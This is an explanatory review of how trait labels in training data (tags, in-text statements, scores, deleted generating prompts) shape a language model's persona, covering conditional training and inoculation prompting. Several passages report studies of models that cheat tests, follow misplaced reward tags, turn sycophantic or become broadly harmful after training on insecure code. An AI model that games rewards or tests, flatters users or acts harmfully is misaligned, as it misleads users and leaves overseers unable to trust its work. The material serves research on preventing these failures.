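# How trait labels in training data shape a language model's persona and behaviour

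## Personality traits, personas and the places a label can take in training

A trait label marks whether a piece of training text shows a personality trait, such as warmth or honesty. Developers and researchers use these labels to change how a language model responds to people. They collect answers, label some "warm" and others "not warm", and train the model on them. The label may be a tag, a sentence, a score, or a record that one answer beat another in a comparison. These forms can have quite different effects, because a model learns by adjusting its predictions of text, and a label can enter that process at more than one point.

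### How a model learns to answer as an assistant

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers adapt such models, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps, where the bar means "given":

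P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, which is the sum of −log P over the tokens that actually came next, where P is the probability the model gave each token. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Each update concerns the probability of a token after a particular stretch of earlier text. Experimenters have to find out how far the change carries over to other contexts, and much of the dispute about trait labels is over this question.

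Pretraining applies this loss to a vast collection of documents and produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Lambert gave the base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

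Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, but each example is a user's message and a good answer. The developer "masks" the message, which means leaving its tokens out of the loss. The message still affects the model's predictions, but the model isn't trained to produce it. A chat template puts markers around each piece of text to show whether its role is system (standing instructions), user or assistant. To get an answer, the software ends the text with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

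Later training stages often work on whole answers instead of single tokens. They compare answers, so, as Lambert points out, they can also show a model what to avoid. Plain SFT has no such signal because it can only make its training text more likely.

### Traits and personas

Pretraining text comes from many writers, so to predict it well, a model must be able to continue text in many voices. *The persona selection model*, an article from Claude's developer Anthropic, calls the characters that a model simulates "personas" and compares discussing their psychology to discussing Hamlet's. According to the article's theory, post-training mostly refines one of these characters, the assistant.

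A trait is a lasting tendency in how a model responds across many situations. A persona is the set of traits, values and manner that a model displays as one consistent speaker, and the assistant is the persona that a chat model shows by default. A consistent persona can still behave differently in different situations. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, give the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends. That person has one persona, which predicts their behaviour when combined with the situation. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas more loosely as collections of correlated propensities. It also distinguishes the persona from the underlying model, since one model can produce many personas and the same persona can appear in several models.

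*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) also distinguishes a pattern in a model's behaviour from the system prompt used to elicit it. A model that is warm only when a prompt requests warmth is following an instruction, which is useful but weaker than having the trait.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. This definition depends on the effect on users, but in practice they trained for features of the text: expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, an informal register and validating language. A single "warm" label covers all of these, so an answer that comforts and an answer that jokes may get the same label. *Personality Latents* (2026) makes this criticism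 of trait-based methods in general, including those that generate dialogue at set levels of the Big Five personality dimensions, because they can control personality only as finely as their categories allow.

### Why developers train character

Character training is the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality, its values and the manner of its responses. It changes the model's weights (its internal numbers), so the persona persists without a prompt. Lambert's 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* describes it as the ordinary methods of post-training with a narrower target.

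One reason to train a model to have character traits is that nobody can write a rule, or a training example, for every situation. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) argues that traits determine how a model reacts to new and difficult cases and to people with very different values. It treats character as part of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) and not only as a product feature. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly hopes that training in a limited set of contexts can bring out a persona whose other good traits then appear in situations the training didn't cover.

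The commercial reasons are at least as clear. Lambert recounts that when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users attached to it objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within about 24 hours. Four months earlier, an update tuned on users' approval had made the same model so sycophantic (flattering, and ready to agree with bad ideas) that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company's tests before release had not caught the problem. Warmth can also reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training five models to be warmer raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average.

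Anthropic's 2024 account outlines the procedure. Staff wrote a list of traits as first-person sentences, including "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude then generated user messages relevant to a given trait. It was shown the traits, wrote several answers to each message, and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, a second model that scores answers, and used those scores to guide Claude's training. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, a prose document on the values and conduct it wants from Claude. The company uses it to produce documents, conversations, answers and rankings for training.

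In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the first open version of such a pipeline. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, including "humorous" and "misaligned", and trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on each persona. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of one model all declined, as the original did, but each in its own style.

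Little else is publicly known. Maiya and colleagues note that the leading laboratories do not disclose full details, and Lambert, in a textbook, describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. Anthropic has described its efforts to shape its models' characteristics as "more of an art than a science". Nobody outside these companies can say with confidence which kinds of label their training data contain, or in what proportions.

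### Four places for a label

Lambert's textbook gives two answers to a user who is panicking about giving a presentation tomorrow. The blunt answer tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the warm one first treats the panic as normal and then gives much the same advice. The table shows a short warm answer to that user with the label "warm" in each of the four possible places.

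| Where the label sits | What the training example looks like |
|---|---|
| In front of the text, as a condition | The tag "warm", then the user's message, then the answer: "That sounds stressful. Do one practice run tonight, then rest." |
| Inside the text, as a statement about a character | A short document: "The assistant is warm with anxious people. To a user who was panicking about a presentation it wrote: 'That sounds stressful. Do one practice run tonight, then rest.'" |
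| Outside the text, as a sign | The user's message and the answer: "That sounds stressful. Do one practice run tonight, then rest." A separate column in the data file marks this answer as one to make more likely. |
| Only in the prompt that generated the data | The user's message and the answer: "That sounds stressful. Do one practice run tonight, then rest." The instruction "Reply warmly" was in the prompt when a model wrote the answer, and the developer deleted it before training. |

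When the tag comes before the message, training raises the probability of the warm answer given both. A developer can then put the same tag before a new message to ask for warmth. The loss contains no term for messages without the tag, so it does not specify how the model will answer those. Minder and colleagues used a similar marker in pretraining. They inserted short first-person moral reflections into documents, put a special assistant token before each one, and excluded that token from the loss. The token marks a speaker rather than a trait, so their work bears on trait labels by analogy.

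When the label is a statement inside the text, the model learns to predict the label too, so the example teaches a claim about the assistant whether or not it also shows the assistant's behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the most detailed recent account of Anthropic's methods, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe training models on documents with several framings, for instance that Claude tends to be a certain way or that Anthropic wants it to be. They note the risk that a model might learn to recite the description without acting on it.

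A label outside the text is never turned into tokens. Instead, the training procedure uses it to determine whether to keep an example, drop it, give it more weight, or push its probability up or down. The simplest use is as a filter. In *Persona Dosing* (2026), researchers instructed a model to show a trait while answering questions, scored each answer for how strongly the trait came through, and sampled 150 answers per trait from those that scored at least 50. The model trained on these answers did not see the scores. A more complex use is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

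When the label appears only in the prompt used to generate the data, the data contains only its effect on the answers. Ibrahim and colleagues made their warm models this way. They had real chatbot answers rewritten in a warmer style, keeping the content as close as possible to the original, then ran SFT on the rewrites. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reported using 1,617 conversations with 3,667 pairs of messages. This modest amount of text made all five models measurably warmer.

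An instruction used to generate training answers can strongly affect the trained model even if it is deleted before training. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempt a model to reach its goal by unethical means, which it did 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 answers that avoided the temptation in similar scenarios reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated answers with extra instructions in the system prompt and removed those instructions before training. The best instructions reduced the rate to about 3%. Because the model never saw the instructions in training, they could affect it only through the wording of the answers, which more often reasoned openly about ethics and values. The trait was ethical conduct rather than warmth, so this result again applies only by analogy.

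Real pipelines put trait labels in more than one place. In the open pipeline of Maiya and colleagues, a teacher model writes answers with a list of character statements in its prompt, and the model under training answers the same messages without the list. For DPO, the teacher's answers are labelled "chosen" and the other model's "rejected". The trait is therefore described in a prompt that the developers later remove, while the chosen and rejected labels, which are outside the text, mark which answers were written with that description. An experiment on such a pipeline cannot, on its own, show whether the description or these labels caused a change in the model's behaviour.

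### An example with 950 warm answers and 50 others

Suppose a developer wants to make an existing chat model warmer using a file of 1,000 chat answers, each to a different user's message. Reviewers have labelled 950 of the answers "warm" and 50 "not warm". The 50 are correct and competent but blunt, like the answer that told the panicking user to stop overthinking. These numbers are invented, but a developer could easily end up with a similarly lopsided file, because a model instructed to be warm will produce mostly warm answers and a few failures.

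The effect of the 50 blunt answers depends on where the labels go. If the labels are tags in front of the answers, the model trains on all 1,000 with the same loss and learns from the 50 what text follows "not warm". If the labels are signs kept outside the text, the developer can use them to discard the blunt answers or train the model to make them less likely. If the labels are statements inside the text, 50 documents that call the assistant blunt would contradict the other 950, unless the developer attributes the blunt answers to another character. And if the only label was an instruction in the generating prompt, and nobody filters the results, the 50 become ordinary demonstrations, and plain SFT trains the model to be blunt in one example out of twenty.

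Would a model trained on this file learn the trait and be warm in untagged conversations unlike any of the 1,000? Would the 950 work as well without the 50? A short test might not settle either question, because a model that had learned a few stock phrases of sympathy could look much the same as one that had become warmer in general.

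## Labels placed in front of the training text

Conditional training means training a model on text that has a label in front of it. With the file of 1,000 chat answers, a developer would take five steps:

1. Score each answer for warmth, using human reviewers or a classifier.
2. Turn the score into a label, such as "warm" above a threshold and "not warm" below it.
3. Put the label in front of the user's message and the answer.
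4. Train on all 1,000 examples with the ordinary next-token loss.
5. Once the model is in use, put "warm" in front of each new message.

The model learns to write both kinds of answer in the first four steps, none of which favours the label "warm". The developer chooses between the two kinds of answer only in the fifth step.

### What the model learns from labelled text

Conditional training maximises this sum over all the examples:

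Σ log P(text | label)

Training on the same file without labels maximises Σ log P(text) instead. The best a model can then do is reproduce the mixture:

P(text) = P(warm) · P(text | warm) + P(not warm) · P(text | not warm)

Suppose that 60% of warm answers open with a sympathetic phrase and no blunt answers do. If the training data held equal numbers of each, a model trained without labels would open with sympathy 30% of the time. A model trained with labels would do so 60% of the time after "warm" and never after "not warm". With 950 warm answers and 50 blunt ones, the model trained without labels would open with sympathy 57% of the time, so adding the "warm" label would make little difference because nearly every example has it.

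As in plain SFT, this training doesn't directly penalise blunt answers. They become less likely after "warm" only because warm answers become more likely and the probabilities must sum to one. Keeping the blunt answers in the training data is still useful, because the model uses the same parameters to predict text after both labels. What it learns from blunt answers about grammar, facts or public speaking can also improve its warm ones.

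### Conditional training against four alternatives

Researchers had already used control labels to choose the style or source of generated text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used them to make models follow human preferences. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens of text. The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following the standard style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. The researchers put a special "good" token in front of those that reached a threshold and a "bad" token in front of the rest. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" token.

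Labelling each sentence worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, possibly because a label on a whole document also covers sentences that don't clearly show the trait. In the short warm answer to the panicking user, "That sounds stressful" is plainly warm, but "Do one practice run tonight, then rest" could come from either kind of answer.

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other objectives, all of which use the scores outside the text:

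- Filtering drops low-scoring documents and repeats the others to fill the same token budget.
- Unlikelihood training applies the ordinary loss to good sentences and lowers the probability of each token in bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression gives each sentence a weight that grows exponentially with its score.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting a prediction of the score.

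This makes the study a fairly direct test of where a label should go. The classifier gave text from a model with ordinary pretraining an average 0.0141 probability of being toxic, and conditional training reduced this to 0.0011. Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted text on every task, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability the most. The researchers measured general ability by how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a far larger model. The two weighting methods removed little unwanted text, and unlikelihood training worked well only on toxicity. Conditional training balanced the two measures most consistently, though filtering beat it on a test of writing working code.

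The same classifier labelled the training sentences and judged the results, so a model could do well by learning what the classifier misses. The researchers also had another model search for prompts that would provoke unwanted text. After ten rounds, conditional training scored up to ten times better than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and personal information, but the attacks were still becoming more effective.

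Labels worked less well when they were added later. The score for personal information was 0.0013 when labels were present from the start of training and 0.0018 when they were added halfway through. Developers usually train character after pretraining, so the headline figures may be too optimistic for them. Toxicity, which in this study includes rude and disrespectful comments, is the closest of the three tasks to a personality trait. The other two are relevant to trait labels only by analogy.

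### How much detail a label should hold

A two-way label is the coarsest possible. Most experiments with finer labels use metadata, such as a document's source, topic or quality, so they too apply to traits only by analogy. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. A quality score with three possible values made no real difference, as the model averaged 46.6 on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7 without labels. A finer score, running from 25 to 50, raised the average to 47.3, and the page's full web address raised it to 47.7. These gains are small, but with either of the finer labels the model needed only 60 billion tokens to reach the level it reached after 100 billion without labels.

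A more detailed label does not always help much. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) found that putting a site name such as en.wikipedia.org before the text raised the average score over ten benchmarks from 55.7 to 56.7. The full page address added only another 0.1, while the ending alone ("org") gave 56.2.

Artificial languages make it possible to measure exactly how detailed a label is. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), five two-way choices determine the grammar behind each text, so there are 32 possible grammars. A label that reveals none, one, three or all five of the choices leaves 32, 16, 4 or 1 possible grammars, respectively. Labelling text "warm" or "not warm" is like revealing one choice and leaving the model to infer the others, such as whether a warm answer comforts,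 jokes or praises.

A written critique can hold more detail than a fixed set of grades. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate documents on qualities such as expertise, accuracy and writing style, and write a one- or two-sentence critique of each. They then put either the critique or an overall grade, one of five from "low" to "high", in front of the document. At test time, they put a grade or a critique describing good work in front of each task.

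A model of 7.5 billion parameters averaged 53.1 over eight benchmarks when trained with grades and 55.7 when trained with critiques. A model trained without labels averaged 46.8 when given grades at test time and 49.6 when given critiques. The lead of critiques over grades comes largely from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the model scored 41.2 with grades and 59.5 with critiques. The lead averages only about 0.4 points on the other seven benchmarks, and critiques did worse than grades on MATH, a harder set of problems.

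The grades helped less in SFT, where they added 0.8 to 1.7 points on three datasets. Cui and colleagues attribute this to earlier data selection, which had already made the data fairly uniform. On one of these datasets, deriving the grades from the judge's pairwise comparisons of documents added a further 0.7 points. Pairwise comparison might also help a developer label answers that all seem about equally warm, although Cui and colleagues did not label personality traits.

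Five grades therefore helped Cui and colleagues' model far more than three quality levels helped Fan and colleagues' model. Differences in the tests could explain this. Fan and colleagues left the label empty at test time, so they measured whether labels had helped the model learn in general. Cui and colleagues supplied a label at test time, and without one their model did about as well as a model trained on unlabelled text. Fan and colleagues' web pages had also already passed a quality filter, which left smaller differences in quality for a coarse score to capture. Cui and colleagues' procedure is closer to how a developer would use a trait label.

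### Personality scores as the condition

In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) used personality itself as the condition, so their study is directly relevant to trait labels. They wanted a language model to answer questionnaires as a varied human population would. Their data came from 15,775 people who had answered 50 questions on the Big Five personality dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each person's label consisted of five numbers, one per dimension.

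The label never became words. A small network turned the five numbers into eight artificial embeddings (the vectors that a model uses in place of tokens) and put them in front of the question. Training adjusted this network and some small added modules, while the language model's original weights stayed fixed. The loss was the conditional one:

−log P(the person's answer | question, five scores)

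The researchers trained on 30 of the questions and kept 20 for testing. They checked whether the simulated answers grouped into the same five dimensions as the human answers, using a similarity measure. On this measure, 1 means an identical pattern and 0.85 counts as fair.

| Condition given to the model | Similarity on the 20 unseen questions | Similarity on a different questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
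| No trait information | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Traits described in the prompt in words, such as "high" | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Trait scores written in the prompt as numbers | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Trait scores as a trained condition | 0.84–0.86 | 0.79–0.80 |

Two random halves of the human sample reached 0.99 on the same 20 questions, so the trained model still missed some of the structure. The comparison also changes both the label format and the training. The prompted models were not trained on the questionnaire data, so the table cannot show whether training with numbers would work better than training with words.

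The model also answered questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, which were not in its training data. Its scores correlated with the Big Five traits in a pattern that resembled the published human one, with an average correlation of 0.87 between the two patterns. But a crude rule that every desirable quality rises with the four desirable traits and falls with neuroticism reached 0.82. Much of the model's match with the human pattern could therefore come from a general link between good traits and good outcomes.

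All of this evidence consists of models' single-digit answers to questions about themselves. A model that gives the right number for agreeableness may or may not be kind to a panicking user.

### Whether the loss includes the label

A developer who puts a label in front of a text can train the model to predict the label as well, or can mask it, as SFT masks the user's message. The difference is one term:

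log P(label, text) = log P(label) + log P(text | label)

Masking removes the first term on the right. Published practice varies.

| Work | Label | Does the loss include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | A "good" or "bad" token before each sentence | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | Site name before the document | No |
| Fan and colleagues | Web address, quality or topic, before or after the document | Only when it comes after |
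| Cui and colleagues | Grade or critique before the document | Yes in pretraining, no in SFT |
| Milano and Marocco | Five trait scores as embeddings | No |

If the label comes first in an example, the model has no earlier text to predict it from, so the extra term can teach it only how common each label is. In the file of 1,000 answers, it would learn to give "warm" a probability of 95%, which doesn't help it write a warm answer.

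Unlike a label at the front of a document, a label inside it follows sentences from which the model can predict it, so the model can also write the label itself. Korbak and colleagues had to set the probability of the "bad" token to zero during generation, since the model could otherwise have produced that token partway through a text and continued with the kind of text it marks.

When a label comes after the text, a model has to judge the text to predict the label. Fan and colleagues found that a coarse quality score in this position raised their average from 46.7 to 47.1, although the same score in front had not helped. A finer score at the end brought almost no gain, even though the model predicted it very accurately. They suspect too much of the model's learning went into the scoring task. By analogy, a "warm" label after an answer would train a model to recognise warmth, but might not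 make it warmer.

Gao and colleagues masked their labels because including them in the loss gave slightly worse benchmark results in early trials. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a compromise used to train a model with 196 billion parameters. StepFun put readable metadata, such as a document's type, language and source, in front of each training text. It included the metadata in the loss for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then masked it. StepFun hypothesises that the model had by then learned to use the metadata, so all further training could go into the text itself.

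SFT normally masks the system message, where Cui and colleagues put the label, so the label's tokens are left out of the loss. A developer who adds a "warm" tag to a system prompt will therefore normally train on P(answer | tag, message) without having to decide whether to mask the tag.

### A new token or an ordinary word

The label could be the English word "kind" or a new token that the model has never seen. A new token gets its meaning only from the differences between the training texts that follow it and those that don't. The model already learned in pretraining what "kind" means, along with near-synonyms such as "gentle" and the opposite, "cruel". The word would therefore probably need fewer examples and work better in combinations missing from the training data, such as "kind but brief". It would probably also carry associations that the developer did not choose. These are inferences,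 and experiments so far have tested only parts of them.

The difference between special tokens and ordinary words matters most after pretraining. When Korbak and colleagues trained models from random weights, every word started out as meaningless to the models as the two special tokens. When they instead added the tokens to models already trained on ordinary text, they set the new embeddings to the average of all the others plus a little noise. Performance still dropped notably for about the first 100 million tokens of further training.

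Gao and colleagues compared meaningful labels with arbitrary ones by replacing each site name with a random string, always using the same string for the same site. The average score was 56.7 with either kind of label. For learning from web text in general, the labels apparently only needed to group documents together. Fan and colleagues put the same five meaningless tokens in front of most of their documents and still recovered part of the gain from metadata, with an average of 47.1. The model had learned to attend to these tokens differently depending on the quality of the text.

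A label's meaning became useful when Gao and colleagues wanted to steer the finished model. They invented a web address for each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com, and put it before the questions. This raised the average score of the model trained with labels from 56.7 to 57.2, and hardly changed the score of a model trained without them. On a set of common-sense questions, a real trivia site's address raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. An invented address can work only if the model has learned to associate its parts with something, so a random string that never occurred in training probably wouldn't work, though the study did not test one.

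Milano and Marocco's results suggest that the model learned what the five trait scores meant from training on human answers, but needed its pretrained understanding of language to apply them to new questions. The scores had almost no effect on the model at first. When Milano and Marocco replaced the language model with a small network that read a numerical summary of each question, similarity on the unseen questions fell to 0.40.

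The closest tests of trait labels come from inoculation prompting, a technique for keeping an unwanted trait out of a model's normal behaviour. Developers put an instruction that asks for the trait in front of every training example that shows it, so that the model ties the trait to the instruction and shows less of it when the instruction is absent. The exact word in the instruction can matter. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training models on insecure code, which can make them harmful in unrelated conversations. Prompts that mentioned "malice" prevented nearly all of this wider harm, while prompts that mentioned being "evil" worked somewhat less well. The training examples were the same, so the difference must come from what the words already meant to the model.

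An arbitrary token can also gain a strong influence. A pilot experiment in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) added a reserved token to a worded instruction of this kind and kept the token's embedding fixed throughout training. The token had a strong effect only in combination with the instruction: the model showed the unwanted trait 74.4% of the time with both, 20.0% with the token and an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt, and at most 17.3% without the token.

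*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a new token as the whole label. The researchers first trained the token alone, with the rest of the model fixed, on about a thousand matched pairs of answers with and without the trait. They then used it in place of an English instruction, and it outperformed other inoculation methods. Contrast alone can therefore give a new token a usable meaning. The method also succeeded because the researchers removed the token from the model before release, whereas users can type an English label to bring the trait back. The researchers aimed to suppress an unwanted trait and did not test whether a token or a word is better for bringing out a wanted one, such as warmth.

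The matched pairs probably matter, because when two answers to the same message differ only in warmth, there is little else a new token could represent. In the file of 1,000 answers, each answer responds to a different message. If the blunt answers happened to be mostly about public speaking, a new "not warm" token could come to mean that topic. The English phrase would at least start out closer to the intended meaning.

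## When a trait appears only with its label

A developer who puts "warm:" in front of every warm answer during training will often want the model to be warm without the prefix, since users won't type it. Without the prefix, the model may be much less warm than its training data. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this effect conditionalisation. They define a model as having conditionalised a trait to a pattern if, after training, it shows the trait substantially more with the pattern than with a wide range of prompts that lack it. The pattern can be a tag, a system prompt or any recurring phrase.

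Conditional training depends on the trait appearing only with its label, because the developer wants the label to turn the trait on and off. This is a fault only when the trait should belong to the assistant's default persona.

### How a label gains control over behaviour

If every warm example in the training data has the prefix "warm:", the rules "be warm" and "be warm after 'warm:'" fit the data equally well, so the loss doesn't favour the more general rule.

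In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) measured how much a model can come to rely on such a label. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with the tag "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. The models could get every training question right either by solving it or by following the tag. When they moved the high score to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97–100% of questions, compared with 12–16% for models trained without tags. When they removed the tags, the models still averaged 72–78% correct, so an ordinary test without tags would not have revealed this reliance.

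The tag's meaning hardly mattered in training, as the nonsense word "Florp" worked just as well as "Reward". Its reliability mattered a great deal more, since on another set of questions a model followed the misplaced tag 5.3% of the time if the tag had been right in half of the training examples, and 94.6% of the time if it had always been right. Two of the models still followed the tag on 97% and 100% of questions when told to ignore it. In a test, DPO also made the model depend on the tag, though Jia and Wu measured only which option letter the model scored highest.

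These tags marked answers rather than traits, so the study applies to personas by analogy. It is most relevant to a developer who accidentally leaves reviewers' scores visible in the training prompts.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses conditionalisation to tie an unwanted trait to a prompt that users will never see. Two groups published the technique in October 2025 in papers with the same main title.

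In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without a special prompt in training, the model picked up both habits. When they trained it with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered ordinary chat messages in English, often still in capitals. In another experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. The researchers added the Spanish prompt only to the Spanish half, and the trained model reliably answered in French.

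Tan and colleagues also tested the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment, or wider harm from narrow training. The prompt prevented most of the wider harm from all three datasets, but the models still learned the narrow habits.

*Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers and colleagues, focuses more on whether a model still learns the useful skill in its training data. They trained smaller open models on code written to cheat its tests, restaurant ratings with a misleading clue, sycophantic maths answers, and toxic but persuasive replies. In all four settings, at least some inoculation prompts reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of skill.

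The sycophancy experiment is the closest of these to a trait label. The training answers praised and confirmed the user's solution to a maths problem. These solutions were always correct, but the model learned to accept wrong ones too. This happened less when the training prompt stated that the solution was correct. A prompt that asked for praise reduced the praise but not the agreement, so naming one trait did not protect against a closely related one. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". However, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt this maths test to rule out shortcuts and found that the technique rarely led models to correct the user.

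### Why naming a trait can leave little to learn

Training changes a model only to the extent that its predictions miss the training text. If a prompt already makes the model playful, a playful answer is unsurprising and adds little to the loss. The model then has little reason to become more playful in general. Wichers and colleagues express this as a rough equation:

change in the trait without the prompt = k × (level in the training data − level with the prompt before training)

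The factor k is the share of the learned change that carries over to conversations without the prompt. Suppose that the training answers score 90 out of 100 for warmth, and that the untrained model scores 20 without a prefix. With invented numbers for the effect of each prefix, the equation gives these results:

| Prefix in training | Warmth with that prefix before training | Left to learn | Warmth without the prefix after training, if k = 1 | The same, if k = 0.5 |
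|---|---|---|---|---|
| "warm:" | 85 | 5 | 25 | 22.5 |
| "florp:" | 20 | 70 | 90 | 55 |

Training without a prefix would bring the model to 90. When the prefix is the word "warm", the model has almost nothing left to learn, so even perfect carry-over would barely help. It still has everything to learn when the prefix is a nonsense word, so the result depends on k, the amount that carries over. Conditionalisation to an arbitrary pattern means a low k.

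Several experiments support this account. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that brought out more of an unwanted trait before training generally prevented it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo prompt that closely resembled a successful one but did not mention the fault, and it gave no protection. They also taught a model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than an instruction to use capitals.

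In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a model the meaning of an invented tag by training it on documents about AI systems that misbehave only when the tag is present. They then trained the model on risky advice with the tag in the system prompt. This reduced risky advice when the tag was absent by an average of 31.5 percentage points, whereas using the same tag without the documents brought no reduction.

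A small removable module can take the place of the prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained such a module to show the unwanted trait, attached it during the main training and then discarded it. The module lowered the loss at the start of training, as the account predicts. It also worked for traits that no prompt could bring out, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to produce it. The simplest version of the module strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did.

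The equation also helps explain which other traits a prompt will weaken. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, with a prompt that asked for brevity. The model kept almost all of the playfulness but learned almost none of the brevity. When they used empathetic and playful answers with a prompt that asked for playfulness, the model also failed to learn empathy. Asking for playful answers had already made the model more empathetic, so it had less empathy left to learn.

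But the account is incomplete. One of the models that Wichers and colleagues trained on cheating code did not respond to any of the inoculation prompts before training, yet training with them still reduced its cheating. Riché and Warncke suggest that a model can learn early in training to link a trait to the prompt, and then no longer needs to learn the trait in general.

### Seven set-ups with irrelevant and reworded prompts

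Both original papers found that unrelated prompts gave little protection, which suggests that the protection comes mostly from a prompt's meaning. Riché and Warncke checked this by repeating and extending seven set-ups from the two papers. They compared a fixed prompt that named the unwanted trait, many rewordings of that prompt (usually thousands), and fixed irrelevant prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise."

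In the first set-up, they trained a model on about 10,000 answers that showed a pair of traits. In one pair, French was the wanted trait and playfulness the unwanted one. An answer about criticisms of James Joyce's *Ulysses* began "Oh mon dieu" and compared the criticisms to little puzzles that never quite fit together. The fixed prompt, which asked for a playful response, suppressed the French as well as the playfulness. Rewording it brought back most of the French but only a little of the playfulness. Prompts unrelated to language or tone also partly or fully suppressed some traits.

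These tests kept a neutral instruction in front of each message. When the researchers removed this instruction too, the irrelevant prompts and the fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both traits completely.

The table gives Riché and Warncke's own rating of the evidence for each effect.

| Set-up: wanted trait / unwanted trait | Irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits | The fixed prompt reduced both traits | Rewording restored some of the wanted trait |
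|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs such as French / playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish / capitals, and the reverse | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice / wider harm | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code / wider harm | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Exploiting a scoring rule / wider harm | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Python exercises | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
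| Persuasive replies / toxicity | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

Spanish and capitals are the clear exception. Irrelevant prompts strengthened both traits on unfamiliar chat messages, which surprised the researchers. The prompts had no effect on maths questions like those in training, where both traits were already close to their maximum. In the medical set-up, an irrelevant prompt about a chess player reduced the wider harm but not the bad advice itself.

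The fixed prompt did not always weaken the wanted trait either. When the researchers added source-citing as a wanted trait to the medical and persuasion set-ups, inoculation did not reduce it. They suspect that the harmful or toxic behaviour had been making the model cite sources less.

Rewording rarely separated two traits as cleanly as it separated French from playfulness. In most other set-ups the unwanted trait came back too, and with insecure code the protection disappeared altogether.

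Each data point in the study comes from a single training run, and the researchers had trouble reproducing the original Python and persuasion experiments. Some inoculation prompts were also instructions to do exactly what the dataset taught, such as giving harmful medical advice. Such a prompt leaves the model nothing to learn, so it can block learning from the whole dataset instead of just one trait.

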